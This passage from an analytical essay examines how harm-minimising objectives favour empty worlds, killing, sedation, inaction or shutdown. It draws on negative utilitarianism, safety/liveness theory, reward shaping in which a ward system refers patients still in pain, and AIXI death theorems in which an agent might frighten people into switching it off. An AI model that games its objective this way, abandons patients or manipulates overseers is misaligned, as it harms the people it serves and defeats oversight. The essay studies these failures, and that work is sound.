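| Lexical threshold | Both, but no happiness can outweigh suffering above a certain amount | If the suffering ahead passes that amount, or outweighs the happiness anyway |
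| Weak, or weighted | Both, with suffering counting more | If suffering, once weighted, exceeds happiness |
| Preference-based | Only frustrated preferences | If killing frustrates less than continued life would |

Smart's argument works without modification against the absolute and lexical versions. The lexical version would protect a world's happiness only if that world contained no suffering, and the absolute version would not protect it even then. Under the threshold version, a paradise with one toothache would be safe, but the actual world probably would not, because defenders of this version tend to set the threshold at things like torture, which will almost certainly continue for some time.

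In the weighted version, the result depends on the amounts of happiness and suffering and on the weight given to suffering. Suppose the future holds 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the future is worth 100 − 60 = 40, and the ruler should leave it alone. If suffering counts ten times as much, the future is worth 100 − 200 = −100, and the ruler should choose destruction. With a weight of one, the theory becomes classical utilitarianism, under which destruction is also better when suffering exceeds happiness.

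The preference-based version starts from a claim that Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, calls *antifrustrationism*: having a preference and satisfying it is exactly as good as never having the preference. Someone who wants a cup of tea and gets one is no better off than someone who never wanted tea. Contestabile (2014), in *Negative Preference Utilitarianism*, sets out what follows for whole lives. A life that satisfied every preference would be worth zero, the same as not existing, and a perfect life of one year would be worth as much as a perfect life of 100. Real lives all contain some frustration, so they all come out below zero. (Contestabile compares this with the early Buddhist aim of ending desire.)

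Most people want to go on living, so killing them frustrates one of their strongest preferences. The preference-based version, unlike the absolute version, therefore has an objection to the weapon, though preventing enough future frustration could still outweigh it. The objection applies only to people who already exist. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would die out and a preference-based negative utilitarian would have little reason to regret it.

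### Replacing everyone with someone happier

Knutsson's main reply is that traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering with equal weight, has the same problem. Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone on Earth and put new beings in their place. The figures might be:

| | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 100 | 40 | 60 |
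| New beings replace humanity | 200 | 130 | 70 |
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A traditional utilitarian should kill and replace everyone, for a gain of 10, but a negative utilitarian should not, because replacement more than triples the suffering. Given all three options, the negative utilitarian would choose the last.

Knutsson finds the killing implied by traditional utilitarianism harder to accept than the killing implied by negative utilitarianism. People often think it permissible to kill to prevent something terrible, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, but few think it permissible to kill to make room for someone happier. The philosopher Dale Jamieson drew attention to the replacement argument in 1984, but academic writers have hardly mentioned it since, though they still cite Smart's argument. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against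 Negative Utilitarianism"*, even Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that many common objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism.

Ajantaival (2022) also compares a world of people who are perfectly content forever, without any intense pleasure, with a world that contains intense bliss for a vast population and then ends in a hell as large as you like. If happiness can offset suffering, enough bliss makes the second world better than the first. Ajantaival finds the second world much worse than an empty one.

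These comparisons are more helpful to someone choosing between two moral theories than to someone choosing an objective, who could reject both. But they do show that negative goals aren't the only ones that can favor removing people. Whether the traditional version is less dangerous depends on how easy it is to make a happier replacement. That was hardly possible in 1958, whereas a ruler could already imagine a weapon that killed everyone.

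AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary from September 2026, argues that replacing humans may soon become practical. If AI systems become sentient, they might get far more pleasure than a human from the same electricity, and there could be far more of them. Someone who wanted to maximize total wellbeing should then give them the resources, even if humans had to go without. The commentary mentions a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describing a compromise in which such beings would get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. It warns that utilitarians in AI companies would accept a risk of human extinction for such a future.

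The commentary is fairly weak evidence of what people in AI companies intend. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks roughly one in ten AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally better than people. But that is one person's guess, and the commentary concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. However, the reasoning from the goal to the replacement is sound and does not involve suffering.

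### Practical reasons against violence

Another reply is that nobody will ever be in the ruler's position. Knutsson lists several reasons why killing everyone might not reduce suffering in practice. If only humans died, wild animals would have more room, and many would lead short, painful lives with no one left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. Pathogens and nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, and advanced AI, the technology most likely to kill everyone, might create far more sentient beings afterwards. But extinction would also prevent humans from spreading suffering into space, and Knutsson doesn't claim to know which effects would outweigh the others.

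Negative utilitarians also need other people's help. Ajantaival argues that they should cooperate with people who have different values, because almost everyone wants to prevent the worst outcomes. Ajantaival also argues that conflict and hostility are among the main things that could lead to suffering on an astronomical scale. They should therefore treat non-violence as practically absolute, even though their theory supports it only because of its consequences.

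Knutsson doesn't think such habits fully answer the objection. A person with good habits might never kill everyone, but the theory would still imply that killing everyone was right whenever it led to the least suffering. Under the theory, it might also be best for at least one person, such as a president, to be prepared to kill everyone. And if the theory ever recommends setting habits aside to calculate, it should do so when the stakes are this high.

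The practical reasons for restraint are good ones for people, who make mistakes, can't act alone and would probably fail. They are less reassuring for an AI system that keeps getting more capable. Such a system would need less human cooperation and be less likely to fail, so these reasons would weaken as its ability to do damage grew.

### Ord's wider case

Several of Ord's objections involve no killing. He argues against the absolute version by imagining a utopia without suffering that is about to lose nearly all of its happiness, leaving people with only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian would have no reason to prevent this loss, even if no one else could. He argues against the lexical version by imagining that one person in the utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn. The theory requires giving up nearly all of the happiness if doing so would prevent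 the pinprick.

Ord argues against the threshold version with a chain of small steps. Suppose 100 steps lead from a pinprick to extreme agony, and each level is twice as bad as the one before. Agony is then 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as bad as a pinprick, which is a finite ratio. If some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick, it seems that some larger amount can outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the threshold version must say that at some step a barely noticeable increase in pain makes it infinitely worse.

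*Against Negative Utilitarianism*, an online critique, quotes Knutsson's answer that further happiness might be worth less and less, so that its total value never exceeds, say, a million units. Happiness could then never outweigh suffering that counts for more than a million units, and no step in the chain would need a sudden jump. Ord partly anticipated this, since he lists among the defender's strange options a small improvement that no amount of happiness could bring about. That doesn't seem all that strange, because many people already think that a billionth happy year adds less than the first.

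Ord thinks his main objection applies to every version of negative utilitarianism. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, measured by how much each contributes to their own wellbeing. If suffering counts ten times as much morally, each trade scores 10 − 50 = −40. A weighted negative utilitarian must then prevent trades that leave everyone better off overall. On the ward, a patient may want painful physiotherapy so that she can dance at her daughter's wedding, and the system would cancel it.

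The most direct answer is to deny that the patient is trading pain for happiness. Knutsson claims never to have had an experience that was better than neutral, and says that even major accomplishments mainly brought relief. If nobody has such experiences, the patient is accepting some pain now to avoid disappointment later, a choice that can be justified under a theory that counts all of her suffering. Ord calls it crazy to think that happiness adds nothing to a person's wellbeing. Knutsson accepts that the two sides may simply disagree at a basic level, but someone writing an objective for other people has to consider what those people would say about their own lives, and most would probably side with Ord.

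Ord also concludes that if most lives contain more suffering than happiness can make up for, saving a life usually makes things worse, and the best healthcare system would save as few lives as possible. Ajantaival (2023), in *Varieties of minimalist moral views*, calls this claim misleading, because a general rule that allowed people to sabotage healthcare would cause more harm than it prevented. That reply may be enough for a person with a broader moral outlook, but a ward system whose only input is pain scores has no rule against sabotage, and its total falls when a patient dies.

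### What happens when we repair the objective

Ajantaival also argues that someone can reject positive goods and still count things other than suffering as harms, such as premature death, failed projects and violence. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that people can combine a priority on reducing suffering with separate values that forbid destroying the world. Those values act as a prohibition, whereas adding deaths to the list of harms changes the minimising goal itself and is less effective than it sounds.

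Suppose 100 people are alive. Each has 40 years left, and together they will have 100 children who live for 80 years each. Everyone suffers one unit of harm a year. A system can let them carry on, stop all births, kill everyone painlessly, or keep everyone permanently sedated while births continue by artificial means. Sedated people suffer nothing. These are the scores under four objectives, where lower is better:

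| Plan | Harm only | Plus 1,000 per death | Plus 10 per year of life cut short | Same, but also counting people never born |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 12,000 | 212,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Stop births | 4,000 | 104,000 | 4,000 | 84,000 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Sedate everyone | 0 | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |

Killing everyone remains the best plan even if each death carries a penalty, however large. All 100 people will die eventually, so killing them now adds no deaths, and it avoids the deaths of the children they would have had.

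Penalising the years of life that people lose works better, because killing everyone now incurs a penalty of 40,000, far more than letting them go on living. But someone who is never born loses no years, so among the plans that leave people awake, stopping births has the lowest penalty, and it still leads to extinction.

To prevent that, the designers could penalise missing years for people who are never born as well. Of the plans that leave people awake, carrying on now wins. Write Y for the number of years that people actually live, out of a possible 12,000. The score is

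harm + 10 × (12,000 − Y) = 120,000 + harm − 10Y

and minimising it is the same as maximising 10Y − harm. Each year of life has become a positive good worth 10. Anyone who wanted a purely negative goal has now given it up, and has to defend the 10. At that rate, a year of life with 9 units of pain is still worth creating. The designers must also say how many people there should have been, since without a figure like 12,000 the system could always improve its score by creating more.

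### Harm to people who might never exist

Many philosophers have tried to avoid this trade by tying harm to particular people. They want to explain why it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable but not wrong to refrain from creating someone who will be happy. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell, 2026) examines theories that explain this by saying that only existing people can suffer harm. A person suffers *comparative* harm if she would have been better off under another option, and *existential* harm if her life is bad and she could have never existed.

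Under these definitions, killing someone with a good life ahead does harm her, so a system that minimised this kind of harm would have a strong reason not to use Smart's weapon on happy people. But the same goal goes wrong when it affects who is born. Campbell illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Jacob Ross, in which the numbers represent wellbeing and anything above zero is a good life:

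| | Anne | Bob | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | never exists | 9 |
| Option 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| Option 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

Option 2 looks best because it gives Anne and Bob good lives. But Bob could have had 1,000 under option 3, so option 2 counts as harming him by 990. Option 1 harms only Anne, by 9, because she could have had 10. Minimising total harm therefore requires option 1, even though it is worse for Anne than option 2 and means Bob never exists. Without option 3, which nobody should choose, minimising harm would have favoured option 2.

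Philosophers have developed more sophisticated theories to handle this case. Campbell shows that two of them sometimes permit creating only a miserable person instead of two people with good lives. Campbell then proves that any theory on which harmless acts are always permissible must have at least one of four serious faults: it has a worse form of the earlier problem of rejecting good lives because they could be better; it permits the sadistic choice just described; it permits unlimited harm; or it sometimes makes every option wrong. Campbell sets aside rights, promises and virtues in the proof, so a separate prohibition might still exclude some of these results. But the proof suggests that a cleverer definition of harm won't by itself make a minimising goal safe when the population can change.

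### Sedation and confinement

Permanent sedation scored best or tied for best in three of the four columns of the repair table. Under it, nobody dies early, goes unborn or is in pain. Requiring survival rules out the world-exploder's solution but still allows permanent sedation, which is much like the ward's total sedation applied to everyone.

The designers could require people to be awake. The system might then confine them, since people kept in a padded room are rarely injured. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands ..." (1947) describes a world like this. Robots called humanoids arrive in a small town with a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They take over people's jobs without charge, forbid suicide, and stop anyone from doing anything that might be dangerous. When people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains, and they then report being happy. Their inventor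 tries to destroy them and fails. After they operate on him, he no longer remembers his life or complains.

A measure of suffering registers the misery that confinement causes, but the humanoids can remove that misery with surgery more easily than they can give people back their freedom. Their directive also includes the positive duties of serving and obeying, but guarding people from harm comes to override them.

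Counting lost freedom as a harm is an obvious next repair. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) revises negative utilitarianism in this direction so that it won't require ending all sentient life. The revised theory aims to reduce the frustration of two needs, the need not to suffer and the need not to have one's autonomy crushed. Both the humanoids' surgery and Smart's weapon would presumably frustrate the second. When helping some people would frustrate the needs of others, the abstract reposted in *Exit Duty Generator by Matti Häyry* calls for deferring the case to a fuller ethical analysis. That is sensible for a philosopher, but a system with this objective would need someone to carry out the analysis, and nearly every decision on a busy ward involves such a conflict.

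### Negativity, aggregation or a changing population?

An objective can favor an empty world even if it doesn't add up harms. If the managers drop the total and ask only that the worst pain on the ward be as low as possible, an empty ward still does best. An empty ward also satisfies "No patient is in pain," which involves no arithmetic.

An empty ward meets the goal "no patient is suffering", but it also meets the goal "every patient is thriving", because it contains no patient who isn't. A hospital that aims for a high average level of health can likewise improve its figures by removing the sickest patient, and one that aims for a high total can replace its patients with healthier ones. Positive goals therefore reward removal too. Negative wording still makes the problem worse, because it gives an empty world the best possible score. When the goal is to maximise total happiness, an empty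 world scores higher only than a world with more suffering than happiness, and a system that replaces people to raise the total has to create better-off successors, which is usually harder than removing the people already there.

The system has no incentive to remove people if the goal covers a fixed group and requires everyone in it to survive. Suppose the goal is to minimize pain among the five patients on the ward this afternoon, and all five must be alive at six o'clock. The system then gains nothing by sending anyone home or letting anyone die, which suggests that the empty world results mainly from letting the population vary. The system could still sedate all five, because the goal leaves out everything people value besides the absence of pain, including being awake.

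A fixed list of people is practical when the objective covers one ward for one afternoon, but not when the objective is "end human suffering". Almost anything a powerful system does over a century would change who is born, so no one could draw up the list in advance.

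## Doing nothing and shutting down as optimal behaviour

With a fixed list of patients, the ward system has no incentive to remove anyone, but it can still avoid causing harm by not acting. For example, it can avoid ordering the wrong drug by never ordering any. The *null action* means doing nothing, or the closest available equivalent, and some negative goals rank it as highly as excellent care. Computer scientists have dealt with a version of this problem since the 1970s, in which a program avoids mistakes by doing nothing.

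### "Never" and "eventually"

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, looked for a way to prove that programs work when several processes run at once. Their steps can interleave in too many ways to test them all. A proof has to cover both *safety properties*, which are claims that something will not happen, and *liveness properties*, which are claims that something must happen. People now usually phrase these as "nothing bad ever happens" and "something good eventually happens".

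In Lamport's main example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the processes never add a message to a full buffer or take one from an empty buffer. The program satisfies this property if both processes do nothing forever. Similarly, a program that never stops can't stop with the wrong answer. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do, so a safety property is much like a prohibition.

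Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its final state forever. A property P is a set of runs. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first *i* states, α for any finite beginning and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is some *i* such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
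- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

A run that breaks a safety property reaches a point after which nothing can repair the violation, whereas a liveness property can still be satisfied whatever has happened so far. "No patient ever receives the wrong blood" is a safety property, because one wrong transfusion violates it permanently. "Every patient who calls a nurse eventually gets one" is a liveness property, because a nurse may still come however long a patient has waited.

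Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given any property P, let S contain every run that never passes a point of no return for P, and let L contain every run except those in S but not in P. A run in both S and L must then be in P. S is a safety property by construction. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If some continuation is in P, it is also in L. If none is, the beginning has already passed a point of no return, so every continuation is outside S and therefore in L.

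For example, "the patient's pain stays below 7 until she has her operation" combines a safety property, "her pain never reaches 7 before the operation", with a liveness property, "the operation eventually happens". A system that does nothing may meet the safety property, but it will fail the liveness property unless someone else arranges the operation. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point about robots, which can usually stay safe by never moving and could reach their destinations more easily by ignoring safety, so most real systems need both kinds of property.

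However, the safety half isn't always the half with negative wording. Alpern and Schneider also proved that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as the program has at least two possible states. For example, "nobody is ever in pain" can be replaced with "either nobody is ever in pain or the lights eventually stay on for good" and "either nobody is ever in pain or the lights eventually stay off for good". Each statement can still be satisfied whatever has happened so far, but the lights can't do both, so a run that satisfies both statements must be free of pain.

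### When standing still breaks the rule

Whether the null action meets a requirement depends on what would happen without the system. Here are four requirements for the ward:

| Requirement | Kind | When a system that does nothing meets it |
|---|---|---|
| The system never orders a drug to which the patient is allergic | Safety | Always |
| No patient stays above 7 for more than an hour | Safety | If no patient would do so untreated |
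| The pain in bed 1 eventually ends | Liveness | If it ends without treatment |
| The pain in bed 1 ends by six o'clock | Safety | If it ends by six without treatment |

Only the rule about the system's own orders is certain to permit doing nothing. If the patient in bed 1 has had a score of 8 for 50 minutes, an idle system has ten minutes before it breaks the rule in the second row. A cessation goal names a harm but is a liveness property, because it requires a change. (A minimising goal fits neither kind, since it ranks runs instead of dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones.)

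Even a program can break a safety property by stopping. Alpern and Schneider give the example of a property that requires a value to differ in any two successive states. The program's own state at least stays unchanged after it stops, whereas nerve blocks wear off and infections spread after the ward system stops.

Adding a deadline turns the liveness property in the third row into the safety property in the fourth, because a failure can't be repaired once six o'clock has passed. The requirement is then easier to test, since no finite test can show that an idle system has failed to do something "eventually". *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that developers typically train and evaluate learning agents on finite episodes, although users often expect them to keep working indefinitely.

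### The dead man's test

Teachers have a simpler way to spot goals that require nothing: the dead person's test, created by the psychologist Ogden Lindsley (Heward, Eshleman and Kimball, 2024, *Ogden R. Lindsley*). Athabasca University's *Precision Teaching* gives the usual wording: "If a dead man can do it, then it ain't behavior." A dead man can refrain from swearing and sit quietly, so neither is a suitable target for a pupil.

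The guide's remedy is to count swearing instead of not swearing, and speaking out loud instead of sitting quietly. This gives the teacher something to record, which is the purpose of the rule. But a dead man still gets the best possible score if the teacher then tries to reduce the count.

In a better example from the guide, a teacher who thinks Ben is a "sloppy eater" could count the times he moves food from his plate to his mouth without spilling it. A dead man would fail this target because, although he spills nothing, he doesn't eat. The target has a safety part (not spilling) and a liveness part (moving the food), so Ben can meet it only by eating without spilling.

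Counting errors has the same weakness as counting swear words. The guide describes two pupils, David and Paul, who both get all their maths answers right, but David solves ten problems in the time Paul solves three. An error count would give both of them the same perfect score as a pupil who handed in a blank page. Precision teachers therefore count correct answers per minute. Lindsley also thought that schools which insist on few errors produce "accuracy addicts", who can't work at anything they mostly get wrong at first.

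A ward system that does nothing passes every test for wrong doses, just as a language model that refuses every request passes every test for harmful answers. "Never give a wrong dose" can still be a good rule, as "don't hit other children" is in a classroom, even though a dead man could follow both. But a goal that fails Lindsley's test needs to be paired with one that a dead man couldn't meet.

### Costs that stop when the run stops

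In the cases so far, doing nothing has only been as good as acting, but in reinforcement learning it can be strictly better. A reinforcement learning agent receives a numerical reward at each step and learns to maximize the total. The total usually *discounts* later rewards, so with a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. When an episode ends, the rewards stop, which adds the same to the total as a reward of zero at every later step.

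Suppose the ward system handles one patient at a time and loses a point for every hour that it has an open case with a patient in pain. If the case stays open forever, the total cost is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

If closing the case carried no penalty, the system would close it immediately, whether or not the patient was still in pain, because its total would be 0 instead of −10.

Closing a case will usually carry some penalty. Say that treatment takes five hours, after which the patient is comfortable and the case closes. The total penalty is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 4.10. The system can also refer the patient to another department, which closes the case within the hour for a penalty of 3. It therefore refers the patient, who is still in pain. The system would complete a three-hour treatment, for a penalty of 2.71, but it would refer the patient if treatment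 took four hours or more.

The developers might try to encourage the system by adding a constant to every reward, including the penalty for a referral:

| Constant added | Keep the case open forever | Treat for five hours | Refer the patient | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.00 | −4.10 | −3.00 | Refer |
| 0.5 | −5.00 | −2.05 | −2.50 | Treat |
| 2 | 10.00 | 4.10 | −1.00 | Keep open |

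The constant is added once for every hour an option lasts, so it can change which option is best only when the options differ in length. Here, a constant of 0.5 adds 5 to the longest option, about 2.05 to treatment and 0.5 to a referral. Treatment is best for constants between about 0.35 and 1. Above 1, every hour earns points, and the system avoids finishing the treatment because the points would then stop.

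The developers could instead penalise referrals more. A penalty above 10 would always deter them, because the running cost can never exceed 10. But the penalty works only on exits that the developers have thought of, and the system will look for another with a smaller penalty. Alternatively, the developers could add a bonus for completing the treatment, so that the objective includes something good to bring about. A bonus of 1.7, paid in the fifth hour, would be just enough to make treatment the best choice.

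One repair that uses only negative rewards is to keep penalising the patient's pain after the case closes. If she stays in pain after a referral, the total penalty is 12 (3 for the first hour and 9 for the rest), against 4.10 for treatment. Adding a constant to every hour, including those after the case closes, would then add the same amount to every option. So negative rewards favour stopping only if stopping also ends the penalties. An objective that covers the patient's pain whether or not the system is running doesn't have this flaw, though someone has to keep measuring the pain.

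### Theorems about an agent's death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this result for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, but that nobody can build because no computer could carry out its calculations. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If it assigns 0.7 to one observation and 0.2 to the only other, 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no observations and takes no actions. They proved that an agent that maximises expected reward treats death exactly like a state that gives zero reward forever.

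The paper's two main results on seeking or avoiding death apply to AIμ, a version of the agent that already knows the true probabilities. Both results assume that at every point at least one available action has a nonzero expected value, and both cover only actions that lead to certain and immediate death.

- Theorem 7: if rewards are bounded and non-negative, AIμ will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death.
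- Theorem 8: if rewards are bounded and negative, and such an action is available, AIμ will take one.

The proofs rely on death having a value of exactly zero. If rewards are non-negative, some other action must have a value above zero, so the agent never chooses death. If rewards are negative, every way of staying alive has a value below zero, so death is the best choice. Subtracting 1 from rewards that lie between 0 and 1 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

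Theorem 8 requires rewards that are always below zero, but a harm measure with a floor gives a reward of zero when there is no harm. An agent that could keep the ward free of pain forever would therefore be indifferent between doing that and dying. If it expected any pain at all, it would choose death, provided pain after its death didn't count.

Martin and colleagues suggest that this could serve as a "tripwire", because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it could, instead of improving itself into something much more dangerous. They concede that such an agent would also be a safety risk, and that a relatively safe way for it to end itself would be hard to design. The agent would have a reason to do whatever ended its run soonest, which might include alarming people into switching it off.

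AIXI itself has to learn the probabilities, and surviving tends to lower its estimate of the risk of death. Suppose an agent starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses, that it is safe and that it has a 10% chance of dying at each step. After it survives 20 steps, the probability it gives to the dangerous hypothesis falls to about 11%, even if that hypothesis is true. Only its own death could be evidence for the dangerous hypothesis, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI eventually becomes certain that the actions it takes won't kill it, although it may still believe that an action it has never tried would.

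### Does missing probability mean death?

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability should be interpreted as a chance of death. AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs, and no general method can determine which of them will keep making predictions forever. The missing probability may therefore mean only that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying.

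One of their examples shows what follows if death is the right reading. At each step, an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1, or a dangerous action that ends the run half the time and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The first reward is weighted by ½, the next by ¼, and so on. Always taking the safe action has an expected return of 1, and always taking the dangerous action has an expected return of ⅔. If both rewards are made negative, these returns become −1 and −⅔. The dangerous action is then the better policy, even though its penalty is twice as large at each step the agent survives, because it probably ends the run soon.

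The missing probability can also be read as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter consider every way of filling it in and value each policy by its worst case. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation gives zero reward forever, so its value is the same as that of death. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst continuation gives −1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, that has a value of −10, while death still has a value of 0. An agent that would seek out missing probability under the death reading would therefore avoid it under this one.

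Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and point out that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Their paper weakens Theorem 8 as a prediction about AIXI-like agents with negative rewards. It doesn't affect the referral example, because the end of a case there is a real event that the developers have defined. The paper also allows a designer to give each finished history its own value, so stopping is no longer worth zero by default.

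### A paused game of Tetris

A well-known program that chose the null action had a positively stated goal. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013), a half-joking paper dated 1 April, presented a general method for playing games on the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. The program had no information about the rules. Numbers in the console's memory, such as the level, tend to go up when a player does well, so the program looked for button presses that would raise them. In Tetris, the player loses when falling blocks pile up to the top of the screen. Just before it would have lost, the program paused the game and left it paused.

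Losing would presumably have lowered some of the numbers, while pausing kept them unchanged, so pausing was the best remaining move. Doing nothing can become the best option under any objective once every other move leads to something worse. With a harm measure, this can happen much earlier. If the ward is quiet and nobody is in pain, doing nothing already scores zero, and good care cannot improve on that score.

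A positive goal can also lead an agent to delay forever even when it is in no danger. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a single reward, worth 1 − 1/*t* if it acts at step *t*. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9, and at step 100 it earns 0.99. Without discounting, waiting one more step always increases the reward, so there is no best time to act, and an agent that keeps waiting earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best time to act is the fourth step.

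### The dark room

The free-energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, holds that living things act to keep their surprise low. The surprise of an observation is −log p, where p is the probability that the creature's internal model gives it. This is a negative goal with a floor of zero, reached when the model is certain of what the creature then observes. Critics object that a creature with this goal should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. A street where four sights are equally likely gives 2 bits of surprise each time the creature looks, while a dark room gives about 0.01 bits when the creature is 99% sure of seeing nothing and sees nothing.

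Defenders of the theory reply that a creature's model covers much more than what it sees. Animals expect to eat, move around and stay warm, so a long stay in a dark room would surprise them greatly. If an animal expects to be fed in 99% of hours, a fed hour gives about 0.01 bits of surprise and a hungry hour gives about 6.6, so a hungry animal has a strong reason to leave.

The reply depends on where the 99% comes from. If the animal learned it from 99 fed hours and one hungry hour, another 300 hungry hours in the dark would teach it to expect hunger about 75% of the time. Hunger would then give only 0.4 bits of surprise and a meal would give 2, so the animal should avoid food. To get the animal out of the room, the expectation of being fed has to stay fixed however much evidence the animal gets against it.

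Evolution could plausibly fix some expectations in this way, but an expectation that experience can't change works like a goal. An animal that keeps its surprise low seeks out whatever its model rates as likely. Laukkonen and colleagues explicitly represented an AI system's goals as prior expectations.

The reply therefore reintroduces positive expectations. A fixed negative expectation, such as not being hungry, would not be enough, because a dead animal meets it too. An expectation of a body temperature of 37°C and food in the stomach rules out death, because it describes an animal that is alive and fed. This isn't a problem for a theory of animals, since evolution can supply the expectations. But the designer of an artificial system that minimises surprise would have to supply them, and would need to know what the system should do instead of sitting in the dark.

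## Choosing a baseline against which to measure harm

Whether a patient has been harmed depends on what her pain score is compared with. Suppose the patient in bed 1 arrives with a score of 8 and reports a 5 after an hour in the system's care. She is 3 points better off than when she arrived. If her pain would have reached 9 without treatment, she is 4 points better off than she would have been untreated. If a nerve block would have ended the pain, she is 5 points worse off than she would have been with one.

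A *baseline* is the state or course of events we compare an outcome to when deciding whether harm occurred. "Cause no harm" has no definite meaning without one. The choice of baseline can turn a negative goal into a positive one. If the baseline is the best result the system could have achieved, every missed benefit counts as harm, and minimising harm is the same as maximising benefit.

### Worse off than otherwise

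The most widely accepted definition of harm is the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an act harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. This works well in ordinary cases. For example, a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug harms the patient because the patient would have been better off without it.

The counterfactual account has trouble with *pre-emption*, in which one cause produces a bad outcome just before another would have. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on this account the heart attack didn't harm him. A system that avoided only counterfactual harm would be free to do any damage that someone else was about to do.

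The account also counts some failures to benefit as harms. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them, that decision counts as harming Robin, because Robin would have been better off without it. Few people would accept this. Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

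Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, kept the account but made the comparison explicit. Someone must name a *default action*, written ā, such as giving a placebo or following standard guidelines. If the system takes action *a* in circumstances *x* and the outcome is *y*, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The sum is over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. P is the probability that the default action would have produced y*, given what actually happened, and U is the person's utility, or how well off she is. Outcomes that would have been no better for her than the actual one add nothing to the harm. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

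Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A harsh drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%. If a drug's effect on a patient doesn't depend on whether she would have recovered untreated, 100 patients divide up like this:

| | Would have lived, lives | Would have died, lives | Would have died, dies | Would have lived, dies |
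|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild drug | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Harsh drug | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, with no treatment as the default. The mild drug then has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, and the harsh drug has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which equals the rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the rise in expected utility over the default, so a system that maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit. They say that doctors, by contrast, systematically prefer the mild drug.

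To give a system that preference, they subtract a penalty from its utility:

V = U − λh

With λ = 1, the mild drug scores 0.8 and the harsh drug 0.7. However, a large λ can lead to more deaths. With λ = 10, the mild drug would score 0.8 and a harsh drug that cured 96% of patients and killed 4% would score 0.76, although 20 in every 100 patients would die with the mild drug and 4 with the harsh one.

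Recovery rates alone don't reveal the harm. In a trial, 80% of patients would recover with either drug and 50% with neither. Those figures would be the same whether, out of every 100 patients, the harsh drug killed 20 who would otherwise have lived or none. Distinguishing these cases requires a causal model of how the drug works. Harm in this sense is therefore harder to measure than recovery, which counts against the claim that harms are easier to identify than benefits.

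Richens and colleagues also prove, under mild conditions, that any objective which scores only actions and outcomes can lead to needless harm after certain changes in the environment. Harm is needless if another action would have done less harm with at least as much expected utility. Designers couldn't prevent this in every new environment by penalising deaths under the harsh drug more heavily in advance, because a change could alter which deaths the drug caused.

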